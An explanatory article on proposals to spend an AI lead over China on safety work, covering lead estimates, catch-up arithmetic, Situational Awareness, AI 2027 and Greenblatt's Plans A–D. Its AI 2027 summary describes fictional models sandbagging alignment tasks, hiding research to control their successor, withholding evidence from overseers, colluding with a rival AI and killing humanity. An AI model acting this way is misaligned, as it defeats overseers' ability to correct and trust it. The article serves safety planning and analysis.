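# Plans to spend a lead in AI on safety, and how large that lead has been

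## What a lead in AI is and what it means to spend it

Companies in the United States and China compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and the American companies are ahead. Researchers and developers have published several plans for the period when AI can do much of the work of improving AI, and many of those plans depend on how far ahead the leader is. The leader would deliberately give up some of its lead by slowing down, or by moving people and computers from making its systems stronger to making them safe, while expecting to stay in front or at least level. People in the field call this spending the lead, or burning it. Most of the planned safety work is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

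How much a lead can improve safety depends on how long it is, who holds it and what rivals do in the meantime. Its length is ambiguous because people use the word "lead" for several different quantities.

### Months, points and chips

The frontier consists of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. The leader is the country or company that has those models, and a follower is any rival behind it. For these plans, a lead is the calendar time between the leader and a follower reaching the same level of ability. If the leader reaches a level in January and the follower reaches it in July, the lead at that level was six months. Nobody can observe the current lead, because the follower has not yet reached the leader's present level and the date when it will is a forecast. The plans require knowing the lead some years from now, when AI is much stronger,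 which is even harder.

A capability gap is the difference in measured ability on a single date. For example, the research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the gap between two models is the difference in their scores. Converting that difference into months requires a rate of progress, so the same gap might represent two months of work in a fast year and six in a slow one.

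A compute lead is an advantage in AI chips and the computing power they supply, usually given as a ratio. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), writes that American developers are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones and that the United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity. The lead in months can't be calculated from the compute ratio alone. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, estimated that the United States had five times the compute but put China only three to six months behind, because both countries divided their chips among many companies and many uses other than AI. It estimated that Google, probably the best supplied American company, had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10%, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek barely 1%. The compute a single project can gather matters more than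 the national total, so a country with far fewer chips could catch up by pooling them. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at about nine to one and regards this, rather than a few months of research, as the real American advantage.

Outsiders who compare public models can measure only the gap between release dates. The true lead is larger than that gap if the leader is holding back a stronger model, and smaller if a follower is. *America First*, an essay from the summer of 2026, argues that American companies could agree to release new capabilities more slowly and still keep their lead by advancing internally. Slower releases would do little about any danger that arises inside a company before release. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, therefore defines pacing by when developers build AI above a given level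 of capability, and the simplest pause it proposes covers internal models as well as public ones.

The length of a lead also depends on whose lead it is. Suppose the best American company is six months ahead of the best Chinese one and one month ahead of its nearest American rival. If the company stops alone, it has one month before the rival catches up. The rival then carries on, so the American lead over China shrinks to five months and stays there. If the government makes every American company stop, their order does not change and the country can spend all six months, but this requires a government willing to impose such a rule.

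### The steps of the argument

Spending a lead on safety works only if some developer or country is ahead, knows roughly by how much, and slows at the right moment. The time it gains must also produce useful safety work, and no follower can overtake it before that work is done. Each of these conditions can fail separately.

A plan to spend a lead can easily fail if the company misjudges how large its lead is. A company that believes it is six months ahead, but is only three months ahead, will lose its lead halfway through a six-month pause and end the pause three months behind. It can test its rivals' released models, but it has to guess at their unreleased work.

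The most detailed reasoning about when to pause is in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* (2026), which summarises research notes that their two authors call a very rough draft. The default plan in the notes is to keep building until the AI systems have enough general ability to take over AI research and the accompanying safety research, and then pause. Stronger AI speeds up safety work, so a month of pause at that point accomplishes more than a month earlier on. Researchers would also be studying systems closer to the ones they are worried about. The drawback is that the company relies for a time on monitoring and restrictions to contain systems that may be scheming, that is, hiding aims of their own. If those restrictions stop working sooner, the company has a reason to pause sooner. A leader with a long lead can also pause early and still have months left to pause again at the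 later point.

All this assumes that managers will choose to stop. The two authors also assume this for planning, but they do not predict it. They guess that companies will run past the relevant thresholds without ever making a deliberate decision, as human staff become too slow to follow what is going on.

Extra time does not automatically make AI safer either. People hope that AI systems will do most of the research, much faster than humans could, but the roadmap predicts that how fast people can understand the results will limit progress. If staff cannot tell whether a result is correct, they have to hold the AI back until they can, and at that stage smarter AI would not help them get more done. A three-month pause may then produce about as much reliable work as people can check in three months. The value of that work depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows. If alignment takes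 five years to solve, six months will not be enough, though they might still lower the risk.

Finally, the follower has to stay behind for longer than the pause itself. In the roadmap, the company ends its pause with a handoff, letting AI systems it has come to trust manage further development, including the design of their own successors. Those systems then face the same rivals, and they have no room to proceed carefully if the company has already used up its whole lead. The roadmap therefore advises using most of the lead and keeping some in reserve.

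### A budget in months

Simple arithmetic illustrates how these quantities are related. It is not a forecast, because real progress is uneven and hard to measure.

Let the unit of progress be what the leader achieves in a month at its former speed. The leader is L units ahead. It slows to a fraction s of its former speed, where s = 0 is a complete stop, and the follower moves at r times that same former speed. Each month the distance shrinks by r − s, so the two are level after

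T = L / (r − s) months, for r greater than s.

T is the catch-up time, and it can differ a good deal from the lead. If r is equal to s or smaller, the follower never draws level. With a lead of six months, three cases come out like this:

| What happens | r | s | Months until parity | Leader's further progress by then, in months at its former speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader stops and the follower keeps going | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
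| The leader halves its speed and the follower keeps going | 1 | 0.5 | 12 | 6 |
| The leader stops and the follower drops to half speed | 0.5 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

Halving its speed gives the leader twelve months before the rival draws level, twice as long as stopping would, but delays its progress by the same six months. Over those twelve months the leader does six months' worth of further capability work, so it reaches that level six months later than it would have at full speed. This holds for every value of s as long as r is 1. A leader whose rival keeps going at the leader's former speed can delay its own progress by at most L before the rival draws level. It can choose whether to take the delay all at one level of capability or spread it over a rising range. By the roadmap's reasoning about the right moment, concentrating the delay late is usually better.

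The delay exceeds L only if the follower slows as well. It might slow if it relies on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, because the leader would stop producing stronger models to learn from. The AI Futures Project argues that slower American work would leave Chinese companies with less capable models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal. *America First* reaches a similar conclusion, but says that this is speculation and that no one has measured how much of any Chinese model derives from American ones. The value r = 0.5 in the table is also an assumption. Even if the follower does slow, it might not do so at once. On the day the leader stops, a follower six months behind still has six months of the leader's existing work to learn from, so it might keep its old speed until it is nearly level and only then find it hard to overtake.

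The roadmap considers an extreme version in which leaked models and algorithms account for most of China's progress. In that case, an early slowdown would give up almost none of the lead, and American companies might advance only as fast as China could without the leaks. In the formula, this sets s equal to r, so China never reaches parity, however long the slowdown lasts.

Other adjustments make the budget smaller. A leader that wants to keep one month of a six-month lead can stop completely for only five months while a follower continues at full speed. A full stop is also hard to achieve. The AI Futures Project suggests enforcing a pause by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers, but concedes that staff could still find ways to run models more efficiently and that companies might stockpile training data beforehand. In the worst case, a rival steals the leader's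 best model and can run it, and both L and T immediately fall to zero, whatever the other two numbers are.

### The idea before 2024

OpenAI made an early commitment of this kind in its 2018 Charter, for the case where another project was ahead. It wrote that it feared late-stage development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If another value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

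The two years in that sentence are the other project's expected distance from AGI, not how far OpenAI would be behind. The promise helps a leader by changing r, since a follower that stops competing no longer closes the gap and the leader can take as long as it likes. But it binds only one follower, OpenAI, which decides for itself whether the leader deserves the help. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

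OpenAI restated the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) as helping other organisations advance safety instead of racing them. The principles the company issued three years later omit it, a change Euronews reported in *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026). In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects periods when the company will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. This allows for a joint slowdown, but Altman does not promise that OpenAI would step aside and does not specify a trigger.

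In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Holden Karnofsky (2023) imagined a company so far ahead that its competitors would need months to catch up. Such a company could put its money, best people and AI systems into safety research, and publish what worked so that everyone could use it. It could also warn the world about danger signs in its own models, offer rivals a share of its profits in return for some control over what they deploy, and lobby for regulation with the credibility of a market leader.

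Most of the essay, however, tells a story in which nobody does this. One character keeps asking for caution and another keeps refusing. The second argues that pressing the government for a halt would ruin the chance of staying at the cutting edge, that serious security would take too long, and that the company cannot spare a larger budget for safety research. He also has evidence, since the company's chart shows worrying incidents falling steeply, but neither character can show whether the AI systems have become safer or just better at not getting caught. A company that did pause would have the same difficulty telling whether the pause had worked.

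Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, also from 2023, explains why a lead of several months might be enough. In that time, a company could have its first roughly human-level systems do huge amounts of alignment research, and prepare demonstrations of risk in case that research failed. Karnofsky was less worried about theft than the formula would suggest, because an attempt might take months and because stolen model weights (the trained parameters) may be of limited use without the software and working methods around them.

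He worried more about whether the leader could be trusted. He disclosed that his wife was president of Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, and held equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He thought it was possible to judge roughly which companies were better actors than others, but he saw no failsafe way to do so. He noted that until AI systems become dangerous enough to threaten everyone, a company's leaders can nearly always argue that they have to move as fast as possible now to do good later.

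## Situational Awareness and AI 2027, two early plans that spend a lead

The idea of spending a lead reached a much wider public in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, online. According to Fortune (2025), people in AI safety circles already knew his writing, but he was little known outside them. The essays argued that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher could plausibly arrive by 2027, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would follow soon after. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States and its allies to have a lead of about two years.

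Ten months later a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the leading American company is only two months ahead and has to decide whether to slow down anyway. The two texts also differ on where a lead comes from. Aschenbrenner relied mainly on keeping American research secret, but in *AI 2027* the secrets leak and computing power determines who is ahead.

### Two years or two months

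Aschenbrenner expected AI to automate AI research, with hundreds of millions of copies making a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He called this the intelligence explosion, and his chapter *Superalignment* explains why it would be dangerous. Developers steer current models largely by training them towards answers that people rate highly. If a model writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has just invented, the raters can't tell whether the code contains a back door. During the explosion, developers would lose the ability to supervise their systems within months, while the consequences of a failure would grow from embarrassing to catastrophic.

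Another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues that developers with a "healthy lead" could "cash in" parts of it for safety. Aschenbrenner thought they might have to slow down at critical moments, for example by delaying six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. Alternatively, they could move a large fraction of their computing power from capabilities to alignment. "A 2 year vs. a 2 month lead could easily make all the difference," he wrote. With a two-month lead, he argued, the United States would have no margin for safety because it would race through its own explosion for fear of China's.

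A country with a two-year lead could stop for six months and still be eighteen months ahead, but a country with a two-month lead would end up four months behind. With a two-year lead, the leader could also take twice as long over the intelligence explosion as Aschenbrenner predicted and finish as China was beginning. With a two-month lead, the two countries would go through most of it at the same time. He offered the six months and the two years as illustrations, and did not derive either from an estimate of how long the safety work would take.

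In the first stage of that work, people would align systems somewhat more capable than themselves. They would use AI assistants to help check other AI systems' work, study whether honesty learned on easy problems carries over to hard ones, and build lie detectors that read a model's internal activity. In the second stage, the aligned systems would do the alignment research for the next generation, and so on. Aschenbrenner wanted very high confidence in the alignment methods before each further step in capability.

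He also wanted defences in case alignment failed. Developers would keep the models on computers with no outside connection, remove dangerous biology and chemistry from the training data, and delay training methods that seemed likely to give a model long-term goals of its own. Monitoring the models might take as much computing power as running them. All of these measures would slow a developer down and use up some of the lead, even without a declared pause.

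The last use Aschenbrenner proposed for the lead was diplomatic. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous weapons. He considered an earlier treaty fanciful because, if a lead of a few months could give a decisive military advantage, each side would have a strong reason to break the agreement in secret.

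By the same reasoning, spending a lead slowly is dangerous. A country that expects to be permanently overpowered has a reason to attack its rival's data centres before that happens, and a pause gives it more time to do so. Aschenbrenner warned about such attacks, but he doesn't count them as a risk of pausing when he argues for a long lead.

### A lead made of secrets

Aschenbrenner did not think that restricting sales of advanced chips to China would be enough to secure a two-year lead. Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, an older American design, and he estimated that a given amount of AI computing cost China two to three times as much in chips. But chips were only 50 to 60% of the cost of a data centre, so China could probably afford the difference. He expected electricity to be a tighter limit on the largest data centres, and in the previous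 decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States had in total.

He expected the lead to come from algorithms, which he credited with at least half of AI progress. Western laboratories had made the recent breakthroughs, and he thought that within a few years their advantage might be equivalent to having a data centre ten or even a hundred times larger. But the lead would disappear if China learned the methods, and he thought Chinese spies could easily get into American laboratories. Unless the laboratories became secure, he expected them to leak key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months.

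Aschenbrenner argued in a footnote that Chinese developers had the practical know-how to use a stolen recipe. They had shown that they could manage large training runs, and someone could pass on the missing ideas in a one-hour call. Stolen weights would be worse, because China could use a copied AI researcher to start its own intelligence explosion, and might then take the lead if it was less cautious.

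He thought only the government could provide enough security. The chapter *The Project* predicts that the leading laboratories will "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), that Congress will spend trillions on chips and power, and that democracies will form a coalition. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. A merged project could also use the whole national lead, because there would be no American rival to overtake it.

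For the plan to work, then, all of the following had to be true:

- American algorithms were far ahead, and stayed ahead as Chinese developers did more research of their own.
- The laboratories could keep out a foreign intelligence service by about the middle of 2026.
- China could not make up for worse algorithms by building more data centres.
- The government took charge before competition between American companies had used up the time.
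- AI systems could do alignment research that people had good reason to trust.
- Whoever was in charge was willing to slow down. Aschenbrenner wrote that no laboratory had so far shown much willingness to make costly sacrifices for safety.

### Objections, and the record since 2024

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that the forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. If AGI arrived later, a lead would be no less useful, but the American position in 2024 would be a poorer guide to the position at that point.

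The essay *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* disputes the prediction of a government takeover. Governments will fight to control AI if it resembles a single all-powerful weapon, but if it is more like an ingredient in thousands of products, they can keep their military uses secret without running the industry. The laboratories might then never merge, and nobody would be able to spend the national lead.

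A US congressional advisory commission on China took up the idea of a state project in 2024, calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). The proposal would help create a lead, but it does not commit anyone to spending it on safety. The same paper supports Aschenbrenner on security, citing a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights.

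A more fundamental objection is that trying to create a lead may cause the danger the lead is meant to reduce. *chanamessinger's Shortform*, a forum post, accepts that better security adds little risk. But Aschenbrenner's position also implies that the United States must accelerate to stay technologically ahead as Chinese research improves. Whether that is worth it depends partly on how likely international cooperation is, and on how likely developers are to muddle through on alignment. The objection is weaker against securing the laboratories than against building ever larger data centres, and Aschenbrenner wanted both. Some readers also pointed out that if he was right about the stakes, publishing the essay online might alert China as effectively as the United States.

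The political part of the forecast had done worst by 2026. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a retrospective on a personal blog, finds his forecasts of computing and energy more convincing than those of political coalitions. It contrasts the security response he expected with what governments did, including loosening export controls and making commercial deals. The 24 months he allowed for securing the laboratories ended in June 2026. The leading American developers are still separate, competing companies, although his date for a government project has not passed. The previous section's estimates of the American lead, three to nine months, are closer to his dangerous case than to his healthy one. Aschenbrenner moved into finance and by October 2025 headed a $1.5 billion hedge fund, according to Fortune.

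### How AI 2027 gets to two months

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about two invented companies, OpenBrain, the American leader, and DeepCent, the best Chinese developer. The team, who work at the AI Futures Project, wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They chose this form to make their forecast concrete, and wrote that much of it was guesswork from 2027 onwards and that events could move up to about five times faster or slower.

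The lead changes as follows. The last three rows belong to two different endings.

| Date in the scenario | What happens | Where DeepCent stands |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain builds the largest data centres in the world | OpenBrain's rivals in general are 3 to 9 months behind |
| Mid-2026 | China begins to merge its companies' AI research | About 6 months behind |
| February 2027 | China steals the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model | Has the same model, but half of OpenBrain's computing power |
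| August to October 2027 | AI systems do most of the research | 2 months behind |
| November 2027, "race" ending | OpenBrain carries on | 3 months behind |
| December 2027, "slowdown" ending | OpenBrain has gone back to a weaker, safer model | Level |
| February 2028, "slowdown" ending | OpenBrain has most of the American computing power | Close behind |

In AI 2027, China's spies believe they will get only one chance to steal a complete model, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. They decide not to take Agent-1 in 2026 and wait for a better model. They then use an insider's credentials to access 25 servers and copy 4% of the file from each, all in less than two hours. The US retaliates with cyberattacks, but these do little damage because China has moved much of its computing power to a closed site.

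The theft lets DeepCent catch up with OpenBrain only briefly, because it gives DeepCent OpenBrain's existing work but not the means to progress as fast. In March, OpenBrain uses thousands of copies of Agent-2 to develop Agent-3. By August, DeepCent is two months behind and working at about half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. It has also lost its last spy, so the gap is more likely to grow than to shrink. A leader can therefore rebuild its lead after a theft if it still progresses faster than its rival.

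A two-month lead is also a much larger capability gap in this scenario than it would be today. By September 2027, Agent-4 speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress about fifty times. At that rate, OpenBrain makes as much progress in two months as human researchers would in roughly eight years. But its human staff still have only two months to read results, argue and decide.

### The same lead, two decisions

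In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. It does better on some alignment tasks when the researchers add random noise to it, which suggests that it was deliberately doing badly. Tools that read its internal activity keep detecting thoughts about deception and takeover. The researchers want to stop using it and have the older Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement. Someone leaks their memo to the press, and in October a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

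The evidence is worrying but not conclusive. Those who want to continue argue that DeepCent is only two months behind, so slowing down would give up the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The summary on the *AI 2027* website adds that the people making the decision would lose a lot of power if they slowed the research.

The story then splits into two endings. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other. The lead, the evidence and the rival are the same in both, and the result changes because two members switch sides. AI 2027 evidently does not treat a two-month lead as settling whether to continue or slow down.

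### The slowdown ending

If the committee slows down, OpenBrain spends its lead and then finds a way to rebuild it. In October it cuts the link through which copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts. It brings in several dozen outside experts, which multiplies its alignment expertise by five. They question isolated copies of the model about its earlier research and get contradictory answers. It turns out that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to understand what happens inside AI systems, and had hidden this to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

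The researchers then build Safer-1, a model that has to reason in readable English. Its aims are still wrong, but people can now see when it is plotting. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, so OpenBrain ends October with a less capable model than it had in September. DeepCent catches up in December.

By then the American government has intervened. In November the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders accept this in return for positions in the merged project. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. Because AI systems now do all the research in both countries, brilliant human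 ideas can no longer make up for a shortage of chips. American cyberattacks and China's precautions against them also slow DeepCent by about 25%, and later by 40%. OpenBrain is ahead again by February 2028.

Kokotajlo and colleagues put the delay from the slowdown at "a few months". The dates in their story allow a closer estimate. Safer-2, in January 2028, is roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October 2027, so OpenBrain takes about three months to regain its earlier capability. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, four months later than in the ending without a slowdown. Both delays are longer than OpenBrain's two-month lead, and it recovers only because the government gives it its rivals' chips.

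In those three months, the team proves that Agent-4 was deceiving it, recovers the research the model had hidden and builds a system whose reasoning people can follow. The team then trains one version after another, reads their reasoning to see what has gone wrong and changes the training method. The result is Safer-2, the first model in the story that is both transparent and aligned.

The race resumes before the work is finished. Safer-3 is less transparent, and researchers allow it to design its successor based on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. They disagree about whether that successor, Safer-4, is aligned, and some beg for more time. OpenBrain has rebuilt its lead but refuses to spend it a second time because DeepCent is close behind.

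The American pause also does not make the Chinese system safe. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned but cannot risk slowing down, so it tries a quick fix, which fails. Its next model betrays China in a secret deal with Safer-4. The Americans do well from this deal because their AI is both loyal and the stronger of the two. If their AI had been loyal but weaker, they would have had a much worse negotiating position.

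### The race ending

If the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain makes quick changes that remove the warning signs without fixing the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4, and by November Agent-5 is in use throughout the company. Agent-5 is good at office politics and keeps alarming evidence from the committee.

Meanwhile the American lead grows to three months. The Chinese leader, frightened by his own experts' case that AI may be misaligned, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" and the president agrees with them. In October they had thought the lead too short to risk. A month later, with a longer lead and a rival willing to pause, they treat the lead as a reason to continue. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people could have kept control.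 The American and Chinese AI systems later make a deal with each other, and in 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

The race ending therefore shows how a short lead makes the people in charge think they can't spare a month for caution, and they get no better at stopping when they have more time. The committee could still have used the two months, as the other ending shows.

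### What the slowdown needed

The better outcome in AI 2027 depends on several favourable events. OpenBrain has to catch its model scheming, and AI 2027 says it is very plausible that a real company would not. An employee has to leak the memo, and the committee has to act on incomplete evidence. Five companies have to give up their chips within weeks without going to court. China has to fail to steal another model, and it has to decide against going to war, which it considers doing.

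Alignment also has to be solvable in about three months with the help of AI. The scenario can't be evidence that it is, because Kokotajlo and colleagues chose the outcome of this ending in advance, and that outcome required three months to be enough. They first wrote the race ending as the most plausible course of events, then went back to the same branching point and looked for the most likely route to a future in which people stay in control.

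The introduction to *AI 2027* says that its goal is predictive accuracy and that it is not a recommendation. Readers could otherwise take the slowdown ending for a plan, and an alarming one, since it gives a small committee control over superintelligence and ends with an AI-assisted coup in China. An appendix endorses the decision to slow down over the decision to race, but does not endorse many of the other choices, and promises "quite different" recommendations. The AI Futures Project's 2026 proposals for pacing American development are later recommendations, meant for companies to follow before an emergency.

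The theft and the vote are still in the future, but the scenario's account of 2026 can be compared with later estimates. It put DeepCent about six months behind in the middle of the year, which is within the range of observers' estimates of the real gap. It was less accurate about how concentrated China's computing power would be. In the story, a single group has almost half of that power by mid-2026 and nearly all of it by August 2027, when China has 10% of the world total. The AI Futures Project's own estimate in *Why America Wins* puts DeepSeek's share at barely 1%. A rival that small would take longer than DeepCent to exploit a stolen model, so a real American leader might get more than two months, unless the Chinese government pooled the country's chips as it does in the story.

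## Plans A to D and how much lead each one needs

In AI 2027, a two-month lead ends well or badly depending on whether a few people are willing to slow down. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, ranked possible futures by how much political will there is to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI. He assigned each one an amount of time for safety work.

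| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, under a strong international agreement | About 10 years | Develop AI slowly and invest heavily in safety |
| B | The US government, without such an agreement | 1 to 3 years | Secure a lead and concentrate on safety |
| C | The leading company | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then hand over quickly to AI systems |
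| D | A small team inside the company | Almost none | Reduce risk with a limited share of the computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to raise political will |

Only Plans B and C spend a lead on safety. Plan A gets its time from the agreement, so nobody has to be ahead. Under Plan D, the leading company may well be several months ahead, but its managers use the lead to stay in front. The table therefore shows how much time people would be willing and able to spend on safety, which can be much less than the lead.

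Greenblatt's range for Plan C overlaps with estimates that the American lead over China is three to nine months. But a company acting alone can spend only its lead over its closest rival, which may be another American company. Plan B needs at least a year, which is longer than any of those estimates of the American lead.

Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. His figure for Plan D was about 45%, according to *The current bottleneck is political will*, a forum post that uses his framework. These are one person's judgements. By July 2026 he had raised his Plan A figure to about 19% and still put Plan D at about 45%. According to the post, reducing the risk from 45% to the original 7% would require a nearly ideal version of Plan A.

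Greenblatt concluded that people should mainly work on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. The forum post objects that his framework treats political will as fixed, even though persuading officials could move the world to a better plan. Its writer discloses running a think tank that does this kind of persuading.

### Two plans called "burn the lead"

The AI Futures Project uses the same letters for slightly different plans. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the group's blog, Nick Marsh also calls Plan B "burn the lead". Under this plan, the US government would build a lead of at least a year by working with willing projects and sabotaging the others. It would develop the most capable AI that people could still control, then spend the lead having that AI do alignment research. Marsh does not base the one-year minimum on an estimate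 of how long the research would take.

In Marsh's Plan C, companies that are somewhat worried about alignment gather as much computing power as they can and speed up to have time to spend later. Until they slow down, they behave much like the companies in Plan D. If they decide they can't slow down after all, they will have carried out Plan D.

Marsh thought Plan A would at least halve the risk of a takeover by AI or by people, compared with Plan B. One reason was that Plan B has no clear ending. Once the United States has spent its lead, it has to impose its will on China, hand control to AI systems that may be misaligned, or negotiate on worse terms than it could have earlier. China might also escalate before any of that happens.

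By July 2026 the label "Burn the Lead" had moved to a different plan. That month the group published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Greenblatt is one of its six authors, and *First look* (Axios, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who had both worked on AI 2027, are also among them. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that the scenario's website calls Plan B "Fight China" and Plan C "Burn the Lead". So a writer who recommends burning the lead may mean a government with a lead of at least a year, or a company that slows down for a month.

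Eli Lifland, another of the six, compared the plans in a supplement, assuming that someone attempts each of them from early 2029. Hamamoto reports his median estimates, along with the range of odds that five of the authors gave for each plan actually happening:

| Plan | Years from AI that automates coding to AI capable of takeover | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance that the plan happens |
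|---|---|---|---|
| A: international slowdown | About 6 | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China's projects | About 2 to 3 | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: slowdown through domestic regulation | About 1.5 | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead | About 1.1 | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race | About 1 | 25% | 25–50% |

The years in the table measure how long the most dangerous period lasts, not the size of the lead. That period would last about a year even if everyone raced, and Plan C adds only about a month. Lifland wrote that he was "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he was confident that Plan A was substantially better than Plans B to D.

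### What the leader does under Plan C

Greenblatt and Larsen worked out Plan C in the alignment roadmap that accompanies AI 2040. They make two main assumptions, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* sets out:

- A responsible company is in the lead. Its managers will take very costly steps to reduce the risk of takeover, such as slowing down for several months. They still lean towards carrying on, and would accept a large chance of takeover to improve their chances of winning.
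- A rival, American or foreign, would overtake the company within 1 to 12 months.

The plan also suits a government that rules out sabotage and will regulate its companies as strictly as it can without losing to China. In that case, the relevant lead is the national one.

The roadmap divides the work into four phases. The company prepares during the first, which has already begun and ends roughly when AI triples the productivity of labour in AI research. In the second, AI systems are useful for safety research but could also do serious damage if they have hidden aims, so the company restricts and monitors them while continuing to build stronger ones. The third phase is the pause, which normally starts once AI could take over the research, and the fourth begins with the handoff.

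When the pause starts is poorly defined. Larsen guessed that AI research would be going 5 to 100 times faster by then than it would without AI, and was only 80% confident that the true figure was in that range. The range easily includes the fiftyfold speed-up from Agent-4, the scheming model in AI 2027. Managers who follow the roadmap could therefore pause with a moderately useful assistant, or with a system as powerful as Agent-4, which nearly takes over OpenBrain.

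Most of the safety work is building tests and using them to improve the systems. Some tests check whether the company's restrictions would hold if an AI tried to get around them. In others, researchers create models that behave as if they had hidden aims, then try out ways to detect and correct this. The rest check whether an AI does honest, competent work on the kinds of task it would take over after the handoff. Researchers keep some of those tasks out of training to see whether the good behaviour carries over to tasks the AI wasn't trained on.

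These last tests are reliable only if the AI is not faking, so the company has to rule out scheming first. According to the roadmap, building the tests may be most of the difficulty. Staff can start building them in the first phase, long before the company pauses, so how much a pause achieves depends partly on the work the company did while it was still racing.

Marsh's Plan B and the roadmap differ on how capable the AI should be before the leading company stops. Marsh would stop at the most capable AI that people can control. The roadmap normally calls for stopping sooner, because it predicts that the bottleneck will be how fast people can understand the results. It keeps Marsh's higher stopping point mainly for cases where the company has given up on a handoff and wants the AI for something else, such as gaining a military advantage that provides more time.

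### Three, nine and twenty-four months

The roadmap includes a rough way to convert calendar time into research. In one of his estimates, Greenblatt assumes that if AI speeds up AI research by a factor of a, it speeds up safety research by a to the power 0.6. Safety gains less because its results are harder to check and its questions are less clear. A fifteenfold speed-up in AI research would then mean about a fivefold speed-up in safety research. Larsen's range of 5 to 100 for AI research would become 2.6 to 16 for safety research.

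If the formula holds, a pause would be worth this much safety work at the normal human pace:

| Length of pause | Safety research 2.6 times faster | 5 times faster | 16 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8 months | 15 months | 4 years |
| 9 months | 2 years | Nearly 4 years | 12 years |
| 24 months | 5 years | 10 years | 32 years |

The last column is probably too generous, because Greenblatt expects safety research to fall slightly further behind as AI becomes more capable. The formula also covers only labour, while research also needs computing power and good judgement. Even so, the table shows that whether a pause is long enough depends heavily on the speed of research. If making a handoff safe would take human researchers three years, then at the middle speed three months would be far too short and nine months would be enough. At the highest speed, three months would be enough.

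The roadmap does not assign tasks to particular months, so what fits into each period is partly guesswork. In three months, a company could run the tests it had already built and fix some of the faults they revealed, but it would have little time to replace a method that failed. The slowdown in AI 2027 succeeds in about three months. However, its co-author Kokotajlo now argues for about ten years of slower and more open development, partly to allow time to solve alignment, in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). AI 2040 calls Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan", as Hamamoto reports, because it expects the safety teams to be understaffed, hurried and overconfident, and a few extra months would not make up for that.

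Greenblatt's Plan C allows nine months at most. A company with that long could probably recover from one bad surprise. Under the roadmap, a company that caught its AI scheming, for example, would reconsider how it was using the system, tell the public, improve its safeguards and study what had happened. If testing and correcting proved too slow, the company could turn to methods that it had strong reasons to trust in advance. The most promising is to make sure that people can read the AI's reasoning, so that it can't scheme unnoticed. But that depends on how the company built the AI, so a company that discovers in month six that it needs readable reasoning may have to train a new AI.

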